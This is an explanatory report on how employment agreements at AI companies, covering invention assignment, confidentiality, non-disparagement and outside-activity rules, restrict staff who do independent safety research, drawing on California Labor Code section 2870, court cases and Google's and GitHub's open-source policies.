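# How invention assignment, confidentiality and non-disparagement terms limit independent safety work by AI company staff

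## The agreements AI staff sign and the safety work they affect

People who join an AI company sign agreements that set out who owns what they create and what they may tell others. Many sign another agreement when they leave. Such terms are ordinary in the technology industry. They matter for AI safety because the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, employ many of the people with inside knowledge of those models. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most have their headquarters in California, but Google DeepMind's is in London.

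Independent safety work means research, tools or public comment on safety that a current or former AI company employee produces outside assigned duties. It can conflict with four kinds of term: invention assignment, confidentiality, non-disparagement and rules on outside activities. The four rarely appear in one document. xAI combines invention assignment and confidentiality in a single form that every employee must sign as a condition of employment. OpenAI has a form with almost the same name, but it put its non-disparagement term in a separate document for departing employees.

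### The four kinds of term

An invention assignment clause transfers to the employer the rights in what an employee creates, within stated limits. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel, in *Brilliant Idea. Now Who Owns the Patent?*, advises companies to have workers "hereby assign" their future inventions. That wording transfers the rights before the inventions exist, whereas an agreement to assign only promises a transfer. In a 2009 case between Stanford University and Roche, a researcher had agreed to assign inventions to the university and later signed a "hereby assign" clause with a company. The company's contract prevailed, although the researcher was employed by the university.

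The word "invention" covers more than patents in these agreements. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer, Xuechen Li, describes the company's form, in which "Inventions" include ideas, software, know-how, discoveries and "any other work product of any nature". A set of test questions for a language model would fit that description. Employees normally sign at hiring, and the clause covers new work throughout their employment. A holdover clause extends it to work done after they leave. State law can narrow these terms. For example, California Labor Code section 2870 exempts some inventions that employees make in their own time. Employers want the clause because they pay for the research and do not want to bargain over each result, or to argue years later about who had the idea and when.

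A confidentiality clause is a promise not to disclose or use the employer's non-public information. xAI's clause covers "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information" belonging to the company, including anything non-public "that a competitor of Company could use to Company's competitive disadvantage". Staff may not disclose, use or publish this information during or after their employment unless their work requires it or a company officer expressly authorises it. The restriction covers information they remember as well as information they copy. xAI also lists "Inventions" among its confidential information, so a safety technique that an employee devises at work is likely to be both confidential and owned by the company.

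The general release that OpenAI gave departing staff, which later leaked, was worded at least as broadly (OpenAI, 2024). Its examples of proprietary information include policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies". Former employees had to keep such information confidential "at all times" and needed the chief operating officer's written consent to disclose any of it. Neither company set an end date for confidentiality.

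The scope of such definitions is disputed. In 2016, a Google product manager sued the company as John Doe, alleging that its agreements in effect barred staff from saying anything about Google, even to each other (Fortune, 2016). In their *Sixth Amended and Supplemental Complaint* (2022), the plaintiffs still argued that Google "defines essentially everything" as confidential. That is one side's account, though the xAI and OpenAI definitions make such a reading understandable.

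Employers have a strong reason to require confidentiality. Under US federal law, information counts as a trade secret only if it has economic value because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Signed confidentiality agreements are evidence of those measures. When xAI sued OpenAI in a separate case, it attached several employee agreements to its amended complaint for this purpose, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. A lab that let its staff talk freely about training methods might lose trade secret protection for them.

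A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the employer. Unlike defamation law, which concerns false statements, it can apply even to criticism that is true or uses only public facts. OpenAI had departing staff promise to refrain from "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The last phrase gives them some room to argue that a measured safety warning is not meant to harm the company's reputation. The release made exceptions for court orders and for rights that no contract can waive, such as the right of US employees to act together over their working conditions.

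OpenAI's non-disparagement promise took effect when departing employees signed it, and it had no end date. Google DeepMind's staff in Britain had the promise in their employment contracts, so it applied from the start of the job and lasted for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that Google has since dropped the ban on criticism after employment for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. Companies use these clauses to protect their standing with customers, investors and recruits. OpenAI also presented its release as a full settlement of claims that would avoid litigation, and settlements often include a promise not to disparage the other side.

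Outside-activity policies specify which side projects, paid work, publications and public statements need the company's approval. Employers tend to keep them in a handbook or code of conduct, which they can usually revise without asking anyone to sign again. Staff typically need written approval before they take a second job, release code or speak to the press about their field. The policy applies from the first day of employment and normally stops applying when the job ends. Employers worry about conflicts of interest, divided attention and outsiders mistaking an engineer's opinion for the company's.

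### How a company enforces them

A lab's quickest remedy against an employee is dismissal, which does not require going to court. Most employment in the United States is at will, so either side can end it at any time, without notice or a stated reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal. A lab that dislikes an employee's blog post therefore does not have to prove that the post broke a clause before firing them. British employees have more protection because, after a qualifying period, an employer needs a fair reason to dismiss them.

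A company can't dismiss someone who has already left, but it may still have leverage over them through their equity. AI staff receive much of their pay in shares or similar units that vest (become theirs) over several years. OpenAI reserved the right to take back a former employee's units if it established a breach of the release. It also made the former employee liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no cap, and for OpenAI's legal fees if the company won.

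A company that sues for damages has to show how much the breach cost it, which is hard when the breach is an opinion or a leaked idea. In its complaint, xAI argues that money alone would not be enough because the harm is so difficult to quantify. Companies therefore also rely on injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. A judge normally grants one only where money could not repair the harm. xAI has its employees agree in advance that any actual or threatened violation would cause "immediate and irreparable injury", and that the company can seek an injunction without posting a bond, which would compensate the employee if the order proved to be wrong. A judge does not have to accept that the harm is irreparable, but the employee's agreement helps the company's case for an injunction.

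xAI accused Li of copying its files to a personal system before leaving for OpenAI. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days. It also barred Li from discussing generative AI with any employee, consultant or customer of OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its confidential information. Li's alleged copying and move to a rival are very different from safety research, and a judge might rule very differently on a researcher who had taken nothing. Still, the order enforced the same kind of agreement that every xAI employee signs.

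Many disputes would never reach a public courtroom. Anyone who applies for a job at OpenAI accepts its *Arbitration Agreement* by submitting the application. The agreement sends claims about trade secrets, breach of contract, whistleblowing and retaliation to a single private arbitrator, whose decision is final. Employees cannot bring their claims as a group, and an award in one case does not settle the same issue in anyone else's. If a former employee persuaded an arbitrator that a gag clause was void, the next one would have to argue the point again. Both sides can still ask a court for a temporary injunction, and employees can still report to government agencies.

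Under the *Arbitration Agreement*, OpenAI pays nearly all the expenses specific to arbitration. Under the 2024 release, the two sides split them equally, and the arbitrator had to award legal fees to the winner except where the law prohibited it. The release's terms give an individual facing a company with OpenAI's resources a reason to avoid any dispute, even one the individual would probably win.

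### Why an unenforceable clause can still deter

A clause that no court would enforce can still change what people do. The best evidence concerns the noncompete, a promise not to work for a rival, which California courts will not enforce. (Google DeepMind has used noncompetes too. Google told Business Insider that it does so "selectively to protect our legitimate interests", given the sensitive nature of the work, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*.)

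Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, asked US employees whether they thought noncompetes were enforceable. About 75% of those in states that enforce noncompetes said yes, as did about 70% in states that do not, according to a review of the study on the legal site Jotwell. The researchers then told some employees what the law was. This changed their beliefs and plans, but unenforceable noncompetes still affected their decisions about taking a new job.

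Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, used data on 11,500 people in the US labour force and found that workers with noncompetes changed jobs less, even in states that do not enforce the clauses. This is a correlation, and people who sign noncompetes may differ from people who do not. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, avoided this problem by running an experiment with two finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, randomly varying whether the contract had a noncompete. Removing the noncompete raised moves between the competing firms by 36–52%. It produced no detectable leak of secrets, but every contract also had a confidentiality clause, so the result does not show that firms can do without confidentiality clauses. In an apparently earlier version of the paper, Cowgill and colleagues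 add that many workers seemed unaware of the noncompete until the firm wrote to them after they had left, so reminder letters may cause much of the effect that people attribute to the contract.

Findings about freelance recruiters changing jobs may not apply to AI researchers criticising a former employer, partly because the researchers have more money and better access to lawyers. There is some direct testimony from AI staff. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and went on to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Commenting on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Barnes recalled signing the release and learning much later from lawyers that it was probably unenforceable. Fear of a financial penalty had never affected Barnes's decisions. The signature probably had some effect anyway, because Barnes wanted a reputation for keeping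 to signed agreements so that labs, for example, would trust Barnes with confidential information. That motive would remain even if a court ruled the release unenforceable.

Barnes also said that a lab can put pressure on critics without any contract, by becoming less keen to collaborate with them, applying its confidentiality rules to them more strictly, or making life harder for their friends who still work there. Another former OpenAI employee in the same discussion had received an email lifting the non-disparagement promise, but spoke only after asking the company for permission, because the duty to keep the agreement itself secret seemed to remain. One commenter, however, doubted that people in AI policy or safety testing felt much constrained in their official duties, since those jobs already give them reasons not to attack companies in public.

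### Three kinds of safety work

An engineer might spend weekends at home writing software that checks whether a chatbot gives different answers when it appears to be under test. Only the owner of software can license it to others, so the engineer can't release the code as open source if the assignment clause gives it to the employer. Even if the engineer owns the code, the outside-activity policy may require permission. Confidentiality terms also apply if the design draws on something the engineer learned at work. The engineer's own laptop may also be open to inspection. xAI requires departing staff who have stored company information on personal systems to delete it and, on reasonable request, to let the company check.

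Sharing findings with outside researchers falls mainly under the confidentiality clause. An employee may know that an internal test went badly, or that a published safety method fails on a newer model, and academics or staff at another lab could use that knowledge. Under definitions as broad as xAI's and OpenAI's, this information is almost certainly confidential, whether the employee shares it in a file or in conversation. The obligation continues after the employee leaves the company.

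Three of the four terms can restrict public criticism of the company. While the critic still works there, the outside-activity policy may require approval for the statement, and at-will employment makes dismissal easy. After the critic leaves, the non-disparagement clause applies, if there is one. Barnes pointed out that a critic who relies on something seen inside the lab is already in breach of confidentiality, so the non-disparagement clause adds a restriction only where the criticism rests on public information. A former employee bound by both promises could not lawfully use even public information to disparage the company, though members of the public could.

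## Who owns a safety tool built in spare time: California Labor Code section 2870

In California, who owns a safety tool that an employee builds in their spare time depends on what the contract assigns and how much state law allows it to assign. The lawyer Charles Tait Graves (2019) surveyed nearly all the reported US disputes of this kind. Without a contract, employees generally own what they invent, unless they were hired to invent it. If an employee used the employer's time or materials, the employer gets only a free licence to use the invention. Assignment clauses replaced this rule with one that favours employers much more, and section 2870 limits what those clauses can cover.

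### What the statute protects

California Labor Code section 2870 first requires the employee to have developed the invention entirely in his or her own time, without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secret information. If the employee used any of these, the statute gives no protection and the assignment clause applies as written.

An invention made wholly outside work can still go to the employer if it relates to the employer's business, or to research and development that the employer is doing or "demonstrably" expects to do. The same is true if the invention results from work the employee did for the employer. If neither exception applies, a clause that claims the invention is unenforceable to that extent, and the rest of the contract survives.

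The first exception applies only if the invention relates to the employer's business or research when the employee conceives it or "reduces it to practice", a patent term that usually means making a version that works. A lab that takes up a subject a year after an engineer finished a tool has no claim on this ground unless it can show that it was already planning the research. If the lab takes up the subject while the engineer is still trying to get the tool working, it may have a claim.

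Graves counts six ways an employer can own an invention under the statute, and any one of them is enough. What counts as "own time" can be unclear for salaried staff who answer messages at night. No court seems to have decided whether a company could define its time as every hour of the week. Quimbee's *Iconix, Inc. v. Tokuda* summarises a 2006 case about two employees of an email security company. One worked on the company's planned slideshow feature for social networks while secretly developing a slideshow for a personal website. The judge granted the company a preliminary injunction and, according to Graves, was open to the idea that the employer's time extends beyond ordinary hours where staff often work long days.

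### Disclosure, notice and proof

Section 2871 of the California Labor Code bars employers from making a job conditional on a clause that section 2870 voids. It also lets them require staff to disclose every invention made during their employment, including those the employer has no right to own. The employer must receive the disclosure in confidence and may set up a process to review who owns what. The law firm Hunton's *Employment Law and Patent Law Collide* explains that requiring disclosure guards against employees who hide an invention until they have left.

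A lab with such a term in its contracts can therefore learn about a tool for testing its models before anyone outside does. Because the duty of confidence falls on the lab, disclosing the tool does not in itself stop the engineer from publishing it, but it gives the lab a chance to claim the tool first.

Section 2872 requires the employer to tell employees in writing that the assignment clause does not cover inventions that fully qualify under section 2870, as the Federal Circuit noted in *Whitewater West Industries v. Alleshouse* (2020). The section also puts the burden of proof on the employee, who has to show that a tool is unrelated to anything the lab was working on or demonstrably planning. That burden is heavy at a company that keeps its research plans secret, because an engineer may have no way of learning those plans before a lawsuit.

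A manager's lack of interest in an invention does not secure the employee's right to it. The Iconix employees argued that a manager and the company's general counsel had shown no interest in their idea, but the judge found that the employees had never fully disclosed it. In other cases that Graves cites, courts reasoned that the employer owned the invention as soon as it was created, so a manager's later indifference did not return it to the employee. A signed release is much safer, and some companies have a committee that issues them.

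### How courts have read "relates to the employer's business"

The leading California case concerns William Marty, an engineer at the defence contractor Cubic. In 1977 he had an idea for a device to train pilots in electronic warfare, wrote it up at home, and showed the manuscript to colleagues as a possible addition to Cubic's pilot-training system. Cubic paid for a study, had one of its programmers help design the circuits, and put Marty in charge of the government programme that followed. Meanwhile, Marty patented the device without telling the company and then refused to assign the patent. Cubic fired him and sued.

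Marty argued that an employer could not take an invention related to its business unless it resulted from the employee's own job. The 1979 text gave this some support. According to the Legislative Intent Service's *Labor Code Section 2870* (2023), it protected an invention that did not relate to the business "or" did not result from the job, so on a literal reading either was enough. Staniforth (1986), in *Cubic Corp. v. Marty*, rejected that reading for the California Court of Appeal because it would have made the words about the employer's business pointless. The current text settles the matter by listing inventions that relate to the business and inventions that result from the job as separate exceptions.

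Staniforth added that Marty would have lost even if the invention were only the manuscript he wrote at home. Cubic did not sell an electronic warfare trainer, but it had planned since 1972 to add one to its system. Marty lost the patent and had to pay Cubic $34,102, the amount the government had withheld from the company during the dispute. He would receive a credit if the government later paid. The contract had promised him a $150 bonus for a patented invention. The court accepted that the contract was take-it-or-leave-it, but did not find it unconscionable.

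Marty was an unsympathetic defendant because he had spent company money on an invention that colleagues believed was for Cubic. An engineer who never brings a tool to work would have a more sympathetic case, but the court's reading of the statute would still apply.

Daniel Watkins kept his invention further from work and still lost it. He designed digital logic at LSI Logic, which made custom chips. In 1993 he and a partner, Narpat Bhandari, founded a company on the side and applied for a patent on a system for simulating and emulating circuits. Bhandari later sued several technology firms for infringing the patent. The firms took a licence from LSI and argued that LSI had owned the patent all along. In *Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Bhandari* (2007), the Northern District of California agreed, 14 years after the patent application. An ownership problem can therefore surface long after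 a project starts, and someone other than the employer can raise it.

LSI's main business was chips, but it used simulation software to check designs before manufacture, and it also developed such software and licensed it to customers. Watkins's side argued that only the business of the employee's own division should count, and that Watkins's division used these tools but did not develop them. The judge rejected this on the facts, because Watkins was already a named inventor on two LSI patents for such tools.

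The judge also rejected it as a reading of the law. Assemblyman Terry Goggin, who wrote the 1979 bill, had argued in a letter that "employer" should mean the smallest relevant unit of a large corporation. He warned that otherwise a conglomerate's business could be so varied that any invention would relate to it. Several companies objected, a Senate committee declined to accept the letter, and the legislature passed the broad wording. Watkins also said that a human resources manager had approved the side project. The judge held that this made no difference even if it was true, because the contract allowed changes only in a signed document.

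A federal trial judge decided *Cadence*, so it does not bind California's courts. *Cubic* carries more weight there because it comes from a state appeals court. Farella Braun + Martel cite both for the view that courts tend to read "related to" broadly, but add that each case depends heavily on its facts.

The employee's side did better in the dispute over Bratz dolls, but the reason was the contract's wording. Carter Bryant designed clothes and hairstyles for collectible Barbies at Mattel, and pitched the idea for Bratz to a competitor, MGA, before leaving. His contract assigned inventions made "at any time during my employment". A trial judge took this to include nights and weekends, and Mattel won almost everything, including control of the Bratz trademarks. In *Mattel, Inc. v. MGA Entertainment, Inc* (Kozinski, 2010), the federal appeals court set that result aside. It held that a jury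 should have decided whether the phrase meant the whole period of employment or only working hours. The court also found it unclear whether "inventions" included mere ideas, which other Mattel contracts listed separately.

Section 2870 appears only in a footnote to that opinion. After the case returned to the trial court, Carter (2011), in *Mattel, Inc. v. MGA Entertainment, Inc*, read the appeal ruling to mean that a contract excluding inventions protected by section 2870 does not necessarily assign everything else. A jury then rejected Mattel's claim to Bratz. An employee can win without the statute if the contract is vague enough. Graves considers the appeal ruling poorly reasoned and doubts that other employees can rely on it. AI staff probably have less room for this argument. xAI's form, for example, expressly covers ideas and any other work product.

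Leaving aside cases about work done after the job ended, Graves found many assignment disputes that employers won and only three that employees won. Of those three, one was Mattel, one was unpublished, and one fell under an older version of the California statute. Most disputes settle or never reach a court, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often a lab would try to claim a weekend project. But they suggest that an employee who ends up in court is likely to lose.

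### Why the exception covers most safety tools

Of these cases, *Cadence* is the closest to AI safety. LSI's engineers used simulation software to find faults in a chip before the company made it, much as an AI lab's staff use safety evaluations and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to find faults in a model before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all do this kind of research and publish some of it. A judge who followed *Cadence* could easily find that a new tool for testing language models relates to that research, even if the employee who built it works in another department.

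A lab can have a claim to a tool that doesn't resemble anything the lab already has. Graves cites a 1992 case in which an employee's product was aimed at a market the employer had "not yet been able to crack", and the employer won. In a 1993 case, IBM won a dispute over an idea about entering text into a computer because the idea related to IBM's business. Neither court applied California law, but the statutes and contracts use similar language.

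As a lab takes on more kinds of safety research, its staff can own fewer of the safety tools they build in their spare time. An engineer at an AI company that did no safety research would have a somewhat better claim, but not a certain one, because software for inspecting language models also relates to the business of making them.

Employers have a reasonable case for a broad exception. Engineers learn at work which problems matter and which approaches have failed, and a company can't easily prove that this knowledge shaped a weekend project. Under a narrow rule, staff could keep their best ideas for themselves. Cubic's lawyers could point to an employee who had done nearly that.

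Courts have not defined the limits of the exception. A lab that sells a general-purpose model could argue that almost any software relates to its business, which is the outcome Goggin feared. Some contracts also define the employer to include affiliated companies, and Graves says it is unclear whether a link to an affiliate's business is enough. No reported case had decided what happens when an employee acts in good faith and does not know that another office is working on the same thing. Watkins couldn't argue good faith, because a lawyer had warned Bhandari before they filed that LSI might own the patent.

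### Copyright gives the engineer a better argument

Copyright protects code as well, and federal law has a separate test for who owns it. A work that an employee prepares within the scope of the job is a "work made for hire" and belongs to the employer from the start, with no need for an assignment clause. To decide what falls within the scope of the job, courts use a three-part test:

- the work is of the kind the employer hired the employee to do;
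- the employee did it substantially within the authorised time and place of work;
- the employee meant it, at least in part, to serve the employer.

Graves argues that this test is fairer to employees than assignment law. In principle the employer has to satisfy all three parts, although courts often discount the second when the other two are met. Under an assignment clause modelled on section 2870, the employer needs only one of the six routes. The employee's role and motives also matter under copyright law but not under the clause. If a receptionist who has signed such a clause writes software at home that relates to the company's business, the company owns it, even though programming isn't part of the job. Graves found ten work-made-for-hire cases that employers won and ten that employees won.

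In one of them, a 2010 California case, the export manager of a company that sold off-road vehicle parts had written software at home to speed up export paperwork. The company asked for an injunction but failed all three parts of the test. Graves points out that under an assignment clause, the company would have had to show only that the software related to its business.

*Avtec Systems v. Peiffer* is the most useful case for a safety engineer. Avtec supplied the US government with simulations of satellite orbits, and Peiffer's duties included writing them. Peiffer used spare time to write an orbit program, let Avtec use it for marketing, and later licensed it to another company. Although the program was clearly the kind of work Peiffer did for Avtec, Peiffer won the copyright because the work was done at home on Peiffer's own equipment and had too little to do with serving Avtec.

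Avtec had also claimed the program as its trade secret. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit rejected the idea that a company could have a trade secret in something another person was legally free to publish. Graves builds on this to argue that if code is not a work made for hire, the employee owns the copyright and can publish the code, so there is no trade secret for an assignment clause to transfer. By this argument, an engineer could release a weekend tool as open source even if it related closely to the lab's research.

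The argument is attractive but risky for an engineer to rely on. The Fourth Circuit does not cover California, and Avtec had not sued under an assignment clause. Graves also treats assignment clauses as covering patents and trade secrets, but some also transfer copyright. Bryant's contract with Mattel assigned copyrights in "inventions", a term that included computer programs. Kozinski accepted that a jury might read the contract to cover works made outside the scope of the job. Graves doubts that a standard contract can undercut the three-part test. But an author can sign over a copyright whether or not the work was made for hire, and a clause that says so clearly may well be enough.

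Copyright covers the code as written, not the method behind it. If the method is patentable and the assignment clause covers it, the lab could own the patent even if the engineer owns the code. The lab could then stop people from using the code.

### A weekend library, one fact at a time

Suppose an engineer maintains a lab's billing system and writes an interpretability library on weekends. The library shows which parts of a language model contribute to a given answer. The engineer uses a personal laptop, published papers and models that anyone can download. The lab has an interpretability team, and the engineer's contract assigns to the lab every invention that section 2870 does not protect.

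The lab probably owns any invention in the library, because the library relates to its research. The engineer has a good claim to the copyright in the code under the three-part test, having written it at home, for the public, in a field outside the job. That claim survives only if the contract does not also assign copyright. If the engineer worked on the interpretability team, the first part of the test would favour the lab, and the result would depend on the engineer's motive. It could be hard to show that a tool for making models safer was not meant, even partly, to help the employer whose models the engineer works on every day.

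**A company laptop.** The lab probably still owns the tool, and the engineer's use of its equipment gives it a second ground for claiming ownership. The laptop would matter most for a tool unrelated to the lab's work, which the engineer would otherwise own. Graves found no ruling on company laptops that staff may also use privately. WSGR, the law firm where Graves is a partner, discussed New York's very similar statute in 2024. It thought an employer could claim an invention developed on a company laptop, but probably not one for which the employee used company equipment only for communication or other side tasks. Watkins had used LSI's email and fax machines for the side business, and the *Cadence* judge did not need to decide whether that was enough.

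**Company model credits.** Many AI staff can run their employer's models for free. If the engineer used company credits to test the library, the lab would probably own it on this ground too. The statute dates from 1979 and does not mention computing credits, but they fit fairly naturally under "supplies" or "facilities". The engineer would have a better argument if the lab had stated in writing that the credits were a perk for personal projects, and a stronger one if the engineer had paid the public price from a personal account. Even then, the lab could argue that the models ran on its equipment.

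The lab's claim is strongest if the engineer built the library around an unpublished technique that a colleague described in an internal meeting. The engineer would then have used trade secret information, and section 2870 would give no protection. The library might also count as a result of the engineer's work, although Graves knew of no published decision on what that phrase means. Even if the engineer owned the copyright, publishing the code would breach the confidentiality clause because it would reveal the lab's secret. If the lab had already published the technique, it would no longer be a secret.

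A library for examining language models relates to the lab's business of building them, even if the lab has no interpretability team. If the engineer instead wrote a tool for checking the control software in heart pacemakers, and the lab had no medical device business or plans for one, the engineer would probably own both the invention and the code. The engineer could still lose the invention by using the company laptop or the credits, and would have to prove that none of the exceptions applied.

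### Washington, New York and Britain

Washington's statute, also from 1979, is much like California's and likewise puts the burden of proof on the employee. It gives employers a slightly narrower claim to inventions related to their business, because the invention has to relate "directly" to that business. "Directly" does not apply to inventions related to the employer's actual or anticipated research, so it would not help an employee who wrote a safety tool while working at a lab with a safety team. The disclosure rules also differ. According to Graves, Washington does not require the employer to keep an employee's disclosure confidential, but it gives the employee a right to disclose the invention to the state's employment security department.

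New York had no such statute until September 2023, when section 203-f of its Labor Law took effect. Its test is nearly identical to California's, with the same exceptions, and WSGR says it applies to contracts signed before then. State senators argued that broad assignment clauses had discouraged people from trying out ideas that could become new businesses, and that California's technology sector had grown under a similar law. Because New York's version has no rule on who must prove ownership, WSGR thinks the burden probably falls on whoever sues, which would help an engineer whose employer had to sue. The firm also advises employers to document the scope of their business so that they can claim everything within it.

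Under British law, ownership depends on the employee's duties instead of the employer's business. Section 39 of the Patents Act 1977 gives the employer an invention made in the course of the employee's normal or specially assigned duties, if those duties could reasonably be expected to lead to an invention. The employer also owns an invention made in the course of duties that carried a special obligation to further its interests, as a senior manager's might. Any other invention belongs to the employee, and section 42 makes a contract term unenforceable so far as it reduces the employee's rights. A Google DeepMind engineer who maintains billing systems would therefore probably own an interpretability method devised at weekends, even though the company studies the subject, but a member of its interpretability team probably would not.

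Copyright matters more than patents for most software, and British engineers have less protection under copyright law. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the employer is the first owner of a work an employee makes in the course of employment, unless they have agreed otherwise. This can include work done at home. In *Penhallurick v MD5* (2021), an employee claimed forensic software partly because he had written it at home, but lost because writing it was part of his job. Section 42 of the Patents Act 1977 covers inventions and patents but not copyright, so a British contract can still claim the code of a weekend project even if the engineer keeps the invention behind it.

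## Getting permission: outside-activity and open-source rules at Google and GitHub

An engineer who isn't sure of owning a weekend project can ask the employer to give up its claim. Google has a committee for such requests. GitHub instead wrote an employment agreement that gives it a narrower claim to employees' work. A lab could apply either approach to the safety tools its staff write at home, though neither is specific to AI safety.

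### Google's release committee

Google has put most of its internal open-source documentation online. VentureBeat's *Google publishes its documentation for open sourcing technology* reported, when the documentation was first released, that nothing like it had been available before. One of the pages, *Creating*, says the company "generally owns" the rights in anything staff develop while they work there. Business Insider's *Google can claim rights over code that its employees write* quoted the company telling staff that its business interests are "so wide and varied" that it probably owns any personal project. That claim is close to what Goggin feared when he wrote the bill behind section 2870. A California court would still ask whether a particular project relates to Google's business, but few engineers would want to go to court over it.

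Google staff can publish a project by two routes, and the ordinary one leaves the copyright with Google. The employee removes proprietary information, adds an Apache 2.0 licence (which lets anyone use and change the code), submits the code for review and gets a manager's approval. Even tiny projects need that approval, because Google does so many things that an engineer may not know what a tool conflicts with. Google's *Releasing Code* tells staff to expect the process to take less than a week. Staff must publish anything related to their work in a GitHub account that Google manages, but they can put a side project in a personal account with a disclaimer.

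This route would be enough for many safety tools, although Google decides whether to release them. An engineer who wants outside researchers to use a test for language models doesn't need to own it, and the open-source licence lets the engineer keep using the code after leaving Google.

Full-time employees in good standing who want to own the copyright themselves can instead apply to the Invention Assignment Review Committee (IARC). Google suggests this for code that staff write for a side business or for someone else, or that they don't plan to release as open source. It says the committee is probably "overkill" for most other projects. According to Business Insider, applicants have to explain why the code does not compete with Google's business and get senior-level approval.

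If the committee agrees, Google gives up the copyright, but VentureBeat pointed out that approval does not include patent rights, so Google could still hold a patent on a method used in the engineer's library. Other people might be safer using a library that Google had released itself under the Apache licence, which includes permission to use the owner's relevant patents.

Google leaves the committee's page out of the public index to its documentation, so the best evidence of how the committee decides comes from people who have applied. Jack Poulson, a former Google research scientist, had run the open-source project Elemental for years before joining. A recruiter assured him that Google would not claim it, but the assurance was not in his written offer. He told Business Insider that the committee took a year to let him keep the copyright, and that Google kept the right to patent the work.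 By then he had stopped maintaining the project, and he said the process "honestly killed" it.

Hector Martin, a former Google engineer, asked the committee to release two projects that he thought were of little interest to the company. The committee released a program for running Linux on a PlayStation 3. It refused, without giving a reason, to release a program for syncing iPhones over USB that Martin had written before he joined Google.

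Both men were unhappy with the policy, and people whose requests went smoothly have less reason to talk to a reporter. But each man got the copyright to one project, so the committee did not refuse every request.

A researcher who joins Google with an existing safety library would face the same problem as Poulson. Under *Releasing Code*, they could still change the library's licence and accept other people's improvements, but to keep writing code for it they would have to follow Google's rules for contributing to open-source projects or get the committee's permission. For academic theses and advisory roles, the page gives staff only an address to write to. It does not mention Google DeepMind, which may have its own procedure.

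### GitHub's narrower claim

GitHub published its Balanced Employee Intellectual Property Agreement in 2017 and invited other companies to use it. Most technology companies take as much control as the law allows over what their employees create, according to GitHub's *Work/life balance in employee intellectual property agreements* (2017). GitHub wanted to encourage what its staff did in their free time, including "open source projects, art, or activism".

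Dice's *GitHub BEIPA Lets Employees Keep Side-Project IP* (2017) quotes the key limit in the first version, under which GitHub could claim something that a person made "as its employee or contractor" and that was "related to an existing or prospective Company product". A link to the company's business was not enough unless the work was also linked to the person's job. Dice added that GitHub did not mind if staff used company time or computers for side projects, as long as they did not take too much of GitHub's intellectual property or services. Under section 2870, by contrast, an employee who uses the company's laptop may lose the statute's protection altogether.

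The first version left some doubt about what counts as work made "as an employee". GitHub revised the agreement in 2020, and its *Inspired by Open Source* (2020) invited further comments and changes. According to GitHub's *Releases*, the main change concerned work that relates to the business but that an employee creates "outside the scope of the employee's job". The company now gets a licence to use such work. The Nivenly Foundation, which suggests that its open-source contributors review the agreement, describes this licence as "non-exclusive and unlimited". The company can use the work however it likes, but the employee still owns it and can let others use it. The company gets no rights in work that relates to neither the job nor the business.

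This would make a large difference to the engineer who maintains a lab's billing system and writes an interpretability library at weekends. Under a clause that claims as much as section 2870 allows, the lab probably owns any invention in the library. Under GitHub's agreement, the engineer would own it and could release it as open source without asking the lab to give up a claim. The lab could use the library without paying for it.

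A member of the lab's interpretability team would gain much less, because the library would probably fall within their job. That is a serious limitation, since the people best able to write safety tools are often employed to write them. GitHub also removed the confidentiality terms from the second version because company policies usually cover them, so a lab's separate rules on confidentiality and outside activities would still apply.

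A frontier lab would have more to lose from such an agreement than GitHub did. If a billing engineer had a valuable idea about training models, the lab could use it, but so could any rival the engineer offered it to. The lab might also find it hard to say where a researcher's job ends if researchers choose their own problems. It could limit the GitHub approach to safety tools, but it would then have to define what counts as one.

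### Code that staff release without permission

If the employer owns the code, an open-source licence attached by the employee has no more legal effect than one from a stranger. People who download the code may then infringe the employer's copyright without knowing it, because infringement under US law does not require intent. Anyone who builds the code into another tool exposes that tool's users to the same risk. The employer can fix this by approving the release afterwards. If it refuses, maintainers of affected projects may have to remove the code.

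Google's *Alphabet CLA Policy and Rationale* gives the example of an engineer who signs an agreement on an employer's behalf without authority and then contributes code to another company's project. If the employer found out and revoked the agreement, the project would probably have to remove the engineer's code and any code the engineer's colleagues contributed under the same agreement.

An AI lab might never object to an unauthorised safety tool, because suing academics over free software that makes models safer would look terrible. But a university or rival lab with cautious lawyers might decline to use code of uncertain ownership, and a lab that disliked the tool's results would have a legal ground for demanding its removal.

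Concern for other people's projects can be enough to keep an engineer from contributing to them. While working at Google, Jonathan Cross wanted to contribute to computer security and privacy projects, such as encrypted email. He told Business Insider that he decided against it because Google might end up owning critical pieces of the projects' code. He left after five years, partly because of the policy, and has since contributed to hundreds of projects.

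To protect themselves, many open-source projects require people to sign a contributor licence agreement before accepting their code. Google has two versions for outside contributors to its projects. Someone who owns the code personally can accept the individual version with a click. If an employer owns the code, the employer has to sign the corporate version and name the staff who may contribute. A director, a more senior manager or a lawyer normally signs for the employer and certifies that they have the authority to do so.

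The corporate version puts the risk back on the employer, because the company that owns the code gives the permission and can't easily argue later that its engineer had no right to give it. Google advises projects to be wary if an ordinary software engineer signs for a company, since a court might find it unreasonable to rely on that signature.

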